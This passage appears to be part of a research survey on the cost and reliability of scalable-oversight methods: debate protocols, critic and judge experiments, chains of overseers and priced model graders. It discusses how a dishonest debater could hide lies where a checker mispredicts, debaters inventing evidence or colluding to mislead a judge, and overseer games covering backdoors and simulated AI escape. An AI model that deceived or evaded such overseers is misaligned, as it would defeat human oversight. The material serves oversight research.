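$$O\!\left(q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^3/\eta^2\right)$$

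calls to models like Alice, where $n$ is the length of the question and $\eta$ is the permitted error in the average reward. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 64 for two sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and more than $10^{89}$ for 99. It arises because Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers. To guarantee that Alice's answers are almost always right, $\eta$ must also shrink as the debate gets deeper, which adds a factor of $\rho^{2(d+1)}$, or 65,536 when $\rho=4$ and $d=3$.

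These are upper bounds, and a trained Bob might manage with far less. But the proof doesn't show how to train one. It constructs Bob with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it on a hard problem. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays.

### Choosing a sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues remove the need for Bob to estimate anything. Each run of their protocol works as follows:

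1. Alice splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims and answers each one true or false. Under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, the answers must lead to Alice's conclusion.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to wrong answers. If the result is above a limit $\rho$, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the debate moves on to it.
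4. After $d$ levels, the judge compares Alice's answer to the last sub-claim with human judgment. Alice wins if they match.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of sub-claims critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge 0$ so that every critical set weighs at least 1, and keeps the total as small as possible:

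$$\text{fbs}=\min\sum_{i=1}^{q}t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every critical set }B.$$

Bob then picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\sum_j t_j$. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a critical set and their weights sum to at least 1. The weights of all the answers sum to at most $\rho$, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$. Alice must then defend that answer, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After $d$ levels, the chance of catching Alice is at least $\rho^{-d}$. Bob never has to know which answer is false, so Alice gains nothing from obfuscation. The measure is the same quantity as the $\rho$ in prover-estimator debate, but here the guarantee holds for every question and every strategy Alice might use.

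Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that a statistical assumption is justified, which everyone agrees to accept if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. By symmetry, Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues work with proportions and get 4. A paper drawn at random from the 66 therefore has about a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie.

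If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one wrong answer would overturn the conclusion. The sensitivity is 50, and Bob might have to check all 50 papers. With a limit of 4, Alice loses immediately, even if the count is correct.

An argument is most sensitive when its conclusion needs all $q$ sub-claims to be true. Its sensitivity is then $q$, and random checking saves nothing. This applies to contracts in which every passage has to be right, and to mathematical proofs, for which the 2025 paper suggests machine-checked proofs instead. Redundancy can reduce the sensitivity, for instance when several tests cover the same code, but somebody has to produce the extra evidence.

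### Repeating the debate

One run of a three-level debate with $\rho=4$ may have only a 1 in $4^3=64$ chance of catching a false answer, so Bob has to repeat it. He needs about $\rho^d\ln(1/\delta)$ runs to bring the chance of missing a false answer down to $\delta$. Li and colleagues let $\delta$ shrink as the question gets longer, which gives $O(\rho^d\log n)$ runs. For $n$ equal to a million and a one-in-a-million chance of a miss, this debate takes 878 runs. The table uses a lower target, a 95% chance of catching a false answer, and assumes that every level is a vote among 99 sub-claims.

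| Levels | Claims at the bottom of the full tree | Minimum chance of a catch per run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |
| 10 | $9\times10^{19}$ | 1 in 1,048,576 | 3.1 million |

Sampling is far better than checking the whole tree at any of these depths. But the number of runs still quadruples with each level, and few operators could pay for the runs needed at ten levels.

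No protocol can avoid this growth under the same assumptions. Li and colleagues prove that if every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, a checker that is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ needs at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ queries to human judgment. For three levels and 95% accuracy, that is 58 queries. The proof assumes that the claims at the bottom of the tree are all different and that the checker can learn about human judgment only through these queries. Classical interactive proofs avoid such limits by using the code of the computation they check, but no such code is available for human judgment.

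### Who pays for the repetitions

The protocol as written sends one claim to human judgment at the end of every run, so 191 runs require 191 judgments. True answers take the most runs to check, because an honest Alice has to complete all 191. If the answer is false, Bob can stop once that comes to light, which takes 64 runs on average at worst. Only timed experiments with human reviewers can show how many minutes each judgment takes.

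The lower bound leaves open whether Bob or the judge must make these queries, because the proof treats them as a single checker. But debaters work from predictions of human judgment, so Bob could go through all 191 runs with copies of Alice, compare each final answer with a prediction of what a person would say, and show a person only a mismatch. If the predictions were perfect, one human judgment would be enough. Li and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they say that sensitive arguments require more inference-time computation.

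So the repetitions always add work for the debaters, and they add work for people too unless the operator trusts Bob's predictions. If Bob mispredicts 1% of the claims at the bottom, an honest Alice will face about two false alarms in 191 runs, which a person can dismiss. The more serious danger is that a dishonest Alice will put her lies where Bob mispredicts, because those claims would never reach a person.

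Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate can also check the same tree with one human judgment, but Alice has to write out the whole tree.

| Ways to check a three-level tree | Human judgments | Sub-claims Alice writes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice writes everything, Bob points to an error | 1 | 980,199 |
| 191 random runs, a person judges each | 191 | 56,727 |
| 191 random runs, Bob predicts the judgments | 1, if Bob predicts perfectly | 56,727 |

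Sampling reduces the debaters' writing by a factor of only 17, not the roughly 15,000 suggested by comparing 64 with 970,299, because Alice writes 99 sub-claims at each of three levels in every run, and 95% confidence takes 191 runs. At 30 tokens per sub-claim and $20 per million output tokens, writing the whole tree costs about $588 and writing the sampled runs costs about $34. Reusing lists from earlier runs would cut the $34 by more than half. An honest Alice also has to know the right answer to every sub-claim, which may take much more computation than writing it down.

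In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. They design protocols without Bob, in which a single model proves its answer to the checker. These protocols work if the answer stays the same when a small share $\varepsilon$ of the human judgments behind it are wrong. In the most efficient version, the number of judgments the checker must request grows as $1/\varepsilon$, and the number of rounds stays constant. If the answer depends on every judgment, the checker would have to verify them all.

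This doesn't stop the work from growing with depth. In the three-level tree of votes, $17^3=4{,}913$ wrong answers at the bottom, about 0.5% of the total, are enough to reverse the conclusion. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ must be below that fraction, so the checker needs around 200 judgments, ignoring constant factors, similar to the 191 runs above.

### What a round count leaves out

If one split by Alice and one choice by Bob count as a round, the ten-level debate has ten rounds. That number is a reasonable guide to delay, because the repeated runs are independent and an operator with enough hardware could do them all at the same time. But it greatly understates the cost, because reaching a 95% chance of catching a lie takes about 31 million rounds in total. Alice's sub-claims alone would cost about $1.9 million at the prices above.

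The sensitivity limit $\rho$ matters as much as the depth. With $\rho=2$ instead of 4, the ten-level debate needs 3,067 runs rather than 3.1 million, but each run still has ten rounds. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one exchange, in which Bob is certain to find any error, but that exchange contains the entire argument. Comparing protocols by round count therefore also requires knowing the length of each round and the chance that a single run finds the error.

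## Debate experiments measured in calls, tokens, minutes and dollars

Experiments with language models show how debate works when debaters argue imperfectly and judges make mistakes, and some also record the resources used. Results up to 2024 were mixed. Elasky and colleagues recount that Khan and colleagues found debate helped judges who could not see the passage under discussion, while Kenton and colleagues found weak or no gains when the judge could see everything.

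Researchers use the word "debate" for two different things. One is the judged debate described so far, which is what scalable oversight needs. In much of the work on "multi-agent debate", several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and take a majority vote, with nobody overseeing them. This voting debate is a way to get better answers from models, so the natural alternative is to ask one model the same question many times and take the most common answer.

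### One critic and five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues asked a weaker judge whether a stronger model's answer was right. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems, where hidden tests determine correctness, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and draw the output exactly. The judge always saw the whole problem. In debate, a proposer writes the answer, a critic says whether it is right and why, and both then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches. Consultancy has no critic. No model has to defend an answer it would mark as wrong, which makes consultancy a fairer baseline than it was in many earlier experiments.

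The team also shortened both protocols. In one version the judge sees only the answer, and in another it sees the answer and the critic's first response, called "one critique" here. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts, with the critic's error rate in the last column.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
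| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 21.7 | 19.5 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 24.2 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 37.0 | 30.3 | 20.0 | 19.3 | 21.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 16.7 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 25.1 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 22.4 | 23.7 |

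The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers so that a judge who approves everything scores badly. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points on the larger Qwen pair, 14.0 on Gemini and 15.7 on Opus. The difference was +1.4 points on gpt-oss and −0.2 on the smaller Qwen pair. Both were within the noise, though the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points on these models.

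Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair met neither condition. The gpt-oss critic was wrong more often than the unaided judge. The gpt-oss judge checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In one programming problem, the critic correctly warned that the code fails when the input is zero. The judge replied with a table of checks that wrongly described the code as having a special case for zero.

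With only five pairs, the condition is at best a well-supported hypothesis. Claude Opus labelled which verdicts involved real checking, and no person has spot-checked its labels. But other evidence also suggests that debate's value depends heavily on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment in which debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not statistically significant.

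On the three pairs that benefited, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, so an operator could have asked the critic directly and got nearly the same error rate for less money. Paying for the judge is worthwhile only when the critic might be lying, and no critic in these experiments was trying to deceive anyone. The results are therefore much better evidence of what a second opinion from an honest strong model is worth than of what a debate between untrusted models is worth.

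Extra computation alone does not explain debate's gain over consultancy. When two independent consultants each defended their own answer, the judge of the larger Qwen pair did not do significantly better than with one (+2.1 points), and the judge of the smaller pair did 5.6 points worse. Debate helped much less with a stronger judge. Replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model raised consultancy's score from 0.692 to 0.805 (1 is perfect), while debate stayed at about 0.835. Debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with a simpler judge prompt to 1.9, which is within the noise.

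### What the rebuttals cost

Elasky and colleagues estimated the tokens, time and money that each protocol used per task. Their estimates exclude writing the original answer, so they suit an operator whose system would have produced that answer anyway.

| Debaters and judge | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 38.0k tokens, 3.5 min, $0.035 | 30.6k tokens, 1.8 min, $0.021 | 60.3k tokens, 5.5 min, $0.059 |
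| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 59.1k tokens, 20 min, $0.22 | 43.4k tokens, 4.3 min, $0.13 | 89.9k tokens, 16.9 min, $0.49 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 89.6k tokens, 17.4 min, $1.48 | 57.2k tokens, 8.8 min, $0.76 | 107.9k tokens, 24.7 min, $1.55 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 22.9k tokens, 20 min, $0.002 | 20.7k tokens, 20 min, $0.002 | 35.6k tokens, 11.0 min, $0.003 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 37.1k tokens, 4.6 min, $0.022 | 27.6k tokens, 1.7 min, $0.012 | 56.3k tokens, 5.2 min, $0.033 |

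Removing the rebuttals saves 42% to 52% of the tokens. On the three pairs that benefit from debate, it saves 51% to 73% of the money and rarely changes the verdict. The judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 96.3% of tasks for the larger Qwen pair, 99.2% for Gemini and 94.1% for Opus. On Gemini, the rebuttals changed one verdict in 120, for the better, at a total cost of about $44. The smaller Qwen judge was easier to sway. Rebuttals moved 104 of its verdicts from rejecting an answer to accepting it and 28 the other way, with no net gain in accuracy.

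The result applies only to judging finished answers. Elasky and colleagues point out that speeches that never change a verdict might still help with training.

The minutes need more careful interpretation than the tokens or dollars. For gpt-oss, they can't be used to compare the shorter protocol with full debate. According to the note under the table, the shorter protocol's 20 minutes, a figure that recurs in the table, result from queues at the provider during one batch of test calls, while the 11 minutes for full debate come from a different batch.

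The 1.8 minutes for the larger Qwen pair is probably too low. For the logic puzzles, Elasky and colleagues say they estimated the time for one critique from the judge's verdict alone. The table for code has no such note, but on all five pairs the time for one critique equals the time for judging the answer without a critic. The critic has to finish before the judge can start, so its time should be added. Full debate took two minutes longer than consultancy on this pair, mostly because of the critic, so one critique would probably take between two and four minutes. All the times come from reruns of about five tasks, which is too few to estimate tail latency.

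The token counts for the Qwen models are estimated from the length of the text. A small rerun using the provider's own counts gave fewer tokens but a similar price. The counts for gpt-oss leave out any hidden reasoning that the provider did not return. The dollar figures are the most reliable measure for Qwen, but they may be too low for gpt-oss.

Operators can use the added cost per wrong verdict prevented. On the larger Qwen pair, one critique adds half a cent per programming problem compared with judging the answer alone, and prevents about ten wrong verdicts in every 100. That is about 5 cents per wrong verdict prevented, compared with roughly 50 cents for Gemini and $2 for Opus. For gpt-oss, adding the critique costs slightly more than judging the answer alone and increases the number of wrong verdicts.

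An operator can't know in advance which case applies. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic against the unaided judge on a small labelled sample before using debate. This step adds a fixed cost and requires good labels. Their automated check of BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 coding tasks, flagged problems such as ambiguous instructions or broken tests in 57% of the tasks. Such faults affect debate more than consultancy, because a critic can truthfully say that correct code will fail a mistaken test.

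### Equal ceilings and unequal use

Comparing protocols fairly means giving each the same budget, and researchers have done this in several ways. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) allowed every protocol at most 960 generated tokens per question. A single answer could use all 960 in one call. A vote had three calls of 320 tokens. A debate had seven calls: two opening answers of up to 192 tokens each, two rebuttals of 128, two closings of 64 and a moderator's verdict of 192. The moderator was the same model as the debaters, so the debate had no weaker overseer.

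They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, on 300 questions from MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and 150 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions and model | One call | Vote of three | Debate, seven calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
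| GSM8K, Llama | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate beat the vote only for Llama on MuSiQue. Both methods had the same token ceiling, but debate used more tokens. On MuSiQue, the median vote used between 26 and 117 tokens depending on the model, while the median debate used between 422 and 518, so debate generated between 4 and 20 times as much text. Even so, only 0.3% of debates used 90% of their allowance. An operator can therefore use the ceiling to find the maximum amount of generated text, but not the typical amount. The ceiling also excludes input tokens, and a debate has to send the question seven times. The vote's poor result for Ministral on GSM8K seems to come from a bad sampling setting, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

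Debate would require fewer calls if an operator could tell which questions need it. A perfect selector among the three protocols would score 57.7% for Llama on MuSiQue, 14 points better than always debating. The best simple rule was a cascade that took three votes and debated only if all three answers differed. It scored 45.0% and debated 25% of questions, so it averaged about 4.7 calls per question instead of seven. Its 1.3-point gain over always debating could easily be chance, but the reduction in calls is certain.

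The rule misses most of the questions that debate could fix. Debate corrected a wrong vote on 47 of Llama's questions, but on 31 of these at least two of the three votes had agreed, so the cascade never escalated them. (The abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, but the detailed table lists only 17 as unanimous.) Three-way disagreement mainly indicates that debate is unlikely to do harm. Debate overturned a correct vote on only two of the 74 questions with three-way disagreement, compared with 35 of the other 226. Asking Llama to reconsider its unanimous answers did not help identify the questions the rule missed, because it changed its answer on all 127.

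### Debates that end in a vote

A more exact way to match budgets is to measure how much each method used and see what repeated sampling achieves with the same amount. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, did this for seven methods with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The baseline drew up to 16 answers to the same question and returned the most common one. The debates used only the two smaller models. Three copies of a model answered, revised their answers over two rounds and took a majority vote, making nine calls per problem.

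No method reliably beat repeated sampling. Debate did worse in all four tests, by 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points, but none of those differences was significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. The clearest losses came from methods in which a model judged or rewrote its own work. In one, the model generates eight answers and picks the one it judges best. When Mirzaei instead chose the most common of the same eight answers, results were 5.3 to 17.3 points better on the two smaller models and 1.3 to 2.0 points better on the largest, though the gains on the largest were not significant.

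In the same study, Reflexion, in which a model retries when it marks its own answer wrong, never retried on the smallest model because that model marked every first answer correct. The method looked efficient because it made only one call. The same thing could happen in any cascade that relies on a model to decide when to escalate. An operator could detect the problem from the escalation rate, but not from accuracy alone.

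Voting can't always replace oversight. It needs answers that a program can compare, so it can't find a majority among ten reviews of a contract. Taking more samples from the same model also doesn't help if the model is usually wrong about the question or is deceptive.

### Debaters who compete and debaters who cooperate

The result of the budget comparison can change when the debaters are different models. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of models to find errors in GPT-4's responses. In their competitive debates, each side defends an assigned position before a judge. In their cooperative debates, the two sides also argue before a judge but are told to add missing evidence and accept good points. Consensus debates have no judge, and the models revise until they agree. The table covers debates between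 Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, with tokens given as the range over three tasks. F2 is a score out of 100 that weights catching errors more heavily than avoiding false alarms.

| Protocol | How it ends | Tokens per debate | Average F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Judge | 13,259–13,327 | 86.3 |
| Competitive | Judge | 11,402–11,485 | 80.2 |
| Consensus | Agreement | 6,642–9,462 | 76.4 |

Each model alone scored about 82, while the competitive debates used more than 11,000 tokens and scored slightly lower. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower score to debaters who invent evidence and overstate their confidence to win. Cooperation used about 16% more tokens and did better.

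The 76.4 figure for consensus is doubtful because the main results table gives 85.5 for the same protocol. The token counts may therefore come from an older run. Over ten repeated runs, cooperative debate averaged 83.1, consensus 82.4 and the better single model 81.0. If the token counts are roughly right, consensus gets most of the benefit for half to 70% of the tokens, although it leaves the operator without a judge.

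Cooperative debate also did better than repeated sampling from either model at about 14,700 tokens, and better than a pooled vote of both models, even when the vote used 28 calls. The benefit seems to come from combining models that make different mistakes. This fits with Mirzaei's negative result, because those debaters were copies of one model. When Chen and colleagues paired GPT-4o mini with itself, cooperative debate scored 80.9, below the 82.2 the model scored alone.

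The published token counts probably overstate what cooperative debate would use in practice. The protocol skips the debate when the two models agree at the start, and the models disagreed on only 25% to 40% of cases. The counts vary so little from case to case that they must exclude cases where the debate was skipped. At those disagreement rates, the average over all cases would be about 3,300 to 5,300 tokens, plus the tokens for the initial answers.

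In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on expert-level questions, with judges weaker than the debaters. At each turn, the two sides look for the point on which they disagree, and each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange stops as soon as they agree, whereas a standard debate always runs to its last round. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, against 49.2% with standard debate. Jiang and colleagues assume that both sides generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would undermine either protocol. The gain therefore comes from relaxing the assumption that debaters may be dishonest, which is the assumption that made debate attractive for oversight.

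Chen and colleagues found that with more rounds, cooperative debate performed about the same and competitive debate performed worse. In a separate test on GSM8K with two small models, competitive debate scored 88.4% with a budget of four calls per question and 56.4% with sixteen.

### Changing the unit of cost

One critique is a full debate without the rebuttals, so it saves calls, tokens, money and time, barring accidents such as the queue for gpt-oss. Compared with consultancy, it used fewer tokens on all five pairs and cost the same or less. It should also be quicker, because it needs two calls in a row instead of three. For the three pairs with a useful critic, one critique was both cheaper and more accurate than consultancy.

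Full debate's advantage over consultancy is less clear. Debate is more accurate on three pairs, but it costs 5% more on Opus and more than twice as much on Gemini, and most of that money goes to rebuttals.

Repeated sampling has an even larger advantage when the operator also pays for input tokens. Mirzaei first counted only generated tokens, then reconstructed the input for the method in which a model picks the best of eight answers. That method uses 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per generated token, because the final call contains all eight solutions, while repeated sampling uses 0.22 to 0.37. Counting both kinds of token equally widened the method's deficit against repeated sampling from 7.7 to 9.1 points in one setting, from 8.1 to 9.3 in another and from 14.1 to 16.8 in a third.

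The change would be smaller if measured in money, because output tokens cost more than input tokens (five times as much on Claude Opus 5.5, for example). At that ratio, charging for input raises the cost of picking the best answer by 16% to 23% relative to plain sampling, compared with 64% to 98% if every token counts the same. The deficit measured in money therefore lies between the two published figures.

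Mirzaei did not store the messages between the debaters and so could not repeat the calculation for debate, but a rough count is possible. On GSM8K, the smallest model wrote 2,539 tokens per debate, or about 280 per call. It read two other solutions in each of the six revisions, or about 3,400 tokens in total, excluding the questions. Counting these tokens would make debate compare less favorably too. Debate would also take longer than sixteen independent samples, because its nine calls run in three successive rounds, while the samples can all run at once.

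With Llama, debate's win over voting on MuSiQue does not hold when the two are compared by tokens, because the debates generated several times as much text. With Ministral, debate used more text than voting and still did worse, so its loss on MuSiQue holds by tokens too. Cooperative debate's lead over repeated sampling holds for both tokens and calls, but nobody has shown that it holds for delay, which the sequential rounds would increase.

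### A few fact checks

Some designs let the judge request extra information during or after the debate. To test whether this helps, one experiment had two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debate 106 questions about three fictional continents, with one copy defending a false answer. Only the debaters could read the page-long description of each continent. After six speeches, the judge could submit a limited number of factual claims to another copy of the 70B model, which looked them up and replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the percentage of debates that the dishonest side won.

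| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 | not tested |

A few checks made both judges worse. The larger judge often erred when a check wrongly contradicted the honest side. For instance, one check was whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not a dispute, so the checker should have returned "not addressed", but it returned "no". The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side and then trusted that side more.

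Each cell up to five checks covers 318 debates, but the cell for 20 checks covers only 39, where a true failure rate as high as 7% could still produce no failures. The experiment therefore does not show that 20 checks are better than none. A better checker would probably remove many of the larger judge's mistakes. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the number of queries as a measure of how thorough the oversight is, since two checks cost more than none and gave this judge five times as many wrong verdicts.

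### Chains of overseers

Recursive supervision can also mean a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. The natural unit of cost is the step. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed at every step of such a chain.

They treated each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and rated both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is $G$ and the opponent's is $H$, the overseer wins with probability

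$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}.$$

Every step has to succeed, so the chance that a chain of $n$ steps holds is the product

$$P(n)=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n.$$

More steps make each game easier, because the gap in ability at each one is smaller. But they also add more chances to fail. Suppose the final model is 500 points more capable than the first overseer in general, and would have a 300-point advantage over it in the oversight game itself. Suppose also that every extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides of the game. The opponent's advantage at each step is then $500/n-200$ points, which gives:

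| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Two steps are best in this example. The overseer's advantage in each game never exceeds 200 points, regardless of the number of steps, and an overseer with a 200-point advantage still loses about one game in four.

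Engels and colleagues fitted the ratings to games between real language models. Of the four games, debate had the highest chance of success, at 51.7% across a gap of 400 points in general ability. The others were the deception game Mafia (13.5%), finding hidden backdoors in code (10.0%) and a simulated escape by an AI system (9.4%). Debate did well because more capable models were better judges but not much better at misleading a judge. All four rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger.

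These are extrapolations from single games, since nobody ran a whole chain. The debate ratings come from questions about common misconceptions, and more capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The calculation also assumes that a failed step ruins everything after it. Longer chains would do better if the operator could reliably detect a failure and repeat the step, but this would require more games.

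## Price and speed measurements of model graders

A single grading call is the simplest kind of oversight to price. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports this price, measured in September 2026, for JEV, a decision model that the company TypeSafe sells as a hosted service. A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of permitted answers and returns a probability for each answer. It writes no text, and TypeSafe charges only for input, at $0.042 per million tokens. The study compared JEV with 16 other judges, four of which are in the table below. The first three columns give the percentage of correct verdicts on three benchmarks. In RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two replies. JudgeBench uses the same task for difficult questions with an objectively right answer. In HaluEval, the judge decides whether a passage supports an answer.

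| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval | Price per 1,000 judgments | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 92.5 | 78.6 | 87.3 | $0.044 | 0.15 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1 | 64.0 | 86.1 | $0.390 | 0.55 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1 | 76.0 | 83.7 | $0.508 | 0.87 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9 | 93.1 | 89.9 | $6.087 | 1.74 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 93.1 | 88.4 | $12.182 | 1.89 s |

JEV cost 277 times less than GPT-6 Astra and was about 13 times faster at the median. The speed gap was slightly wider at the 95th percentile, where JEV took 0.24 seconds and GPT-6 Astra took 3.86. These times come from 120 calls per judge, so each 95th-percentile figure depends on about six slow calls.

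Over all 4,850 judgments in the three benchmarks, JEV was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6. That average is a poor guide to any particular use, because HaluEval supplies 62% of the judgments and JudgeBench only 7%. JEV was about as accurate as GPT-6 when the judge could reach a verdict directly from the text, but less accurate when the verdict required reasoning, with a gap of 27.6 points on logic puzzles.

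The factor of 277 also depends on comparing JEV with GPT-6. GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 at half the price, and JEV is 138 times cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6's price at the same settings also varied with the material: it cost $7.60 per 1,000 judgments over the three full benchmarks, $12.18 on the 120 timed calls, which contained a larger share of hard questions, and $16.60 on a later set of still harder pairs.

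All four authors work at Carnegie Mellon University. They acknowledge funding from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and their university, as well as free API credits from OpenAI, which makes several of the competing judges. They list no support from TypeSafe.

### Judging by criterion

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested JEV in the same month on a different task, applying the separate criteria of a rubric. They work at the University of Pennsylvania and state that neither TypeSafe nor its competitors gave them any incentive. They used 1,021 texts that people had already graded, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. Each text had several criteria, for a total of 5,003 judgments. They compared JEV with three language models that their vendors sell as fast and cheap.

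| Judge | Total cost | Cost per 1,000 criteria judged | Multiple of JEV's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | $0.063 | $0.013 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $0.37 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, estimated | $3.14 | $0.63 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, billed | $4.18 | $0.84 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $4.11 | 325 |

In 27 comparisons of accuracy, JEV was significantly worse in four and significantly better in four.

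DeepSeek's bill was a third higher than estimated. The testing software had priced nearly all the requests at DeepSeek's own list prices, but they went through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies, many of which charge more. List prices are also a poor guide to Gemini's cost because they don't reflect how many tokens it generates. Gemini charges three to four times as much per token as Luna, but its bill was 11 times as high. On the seven sets of texts with graded scales, it generated almost eight times as many reasoning tokens as Luna.

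These figures are for language models that judged one criterion per call. Rao and Callison-Burch also had them judge a whole rubric in one call, which reduced the number of calls from 5,003 to 1,021. Judging each criterion separately took nearly five times as many calls but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. The extra calls repeat the instructions and the text being graded, but the model has to reason about every criterion either way. With DeepSeek, grading the whole rubric at once reduced the cost by only 18%, because OpenRouter sent the whole-rubric requests to a more expensive mix of hosts. At DeepSeek's list prices, the saving would have been about 36%.

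One reason to pay for separate calls is that when people grade several qualities at once, a strong impression of one tends to affect how they grade the others. Earlier research found related effects in model graders. In this comparison, though, switching to whole rubrics did not change the main findings about accuracy.

Each additional criterion adds only one question to a JEV request, so JEV's price advantage over Gemini was larger when there were more criteria. It ranged from a factor of 121 on texts with an average of two criteria to a factor of 770 on dialogues with ten.

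### One score per answer or one verdict per pair

Comparing answers with each other can take far more calls than scoring them. Scoring $n$ answers takes $n$ calls, while comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$, or $n(n-1)$ if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. For 100 answers, scoring takes 100 calls and comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900. Comparing each answer with eight fixed reference answers, also in both orders, takes 1,600.

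*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), a study from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, gives prices for absolute scoring and pairwise judging. The researchers tested whether a judge could tell how capable a new model is from the way it solves easy tasks, even when the best models all score near the maximum on them. In absolute scoring, the judge read one correct solution and rated the capability of the model that wrote it from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it read two correct solutions and chose which came from the more capable model. The researchers then used earlier models of known ability to convert these verdicts into predictions of how each new model would do on harder tasks.

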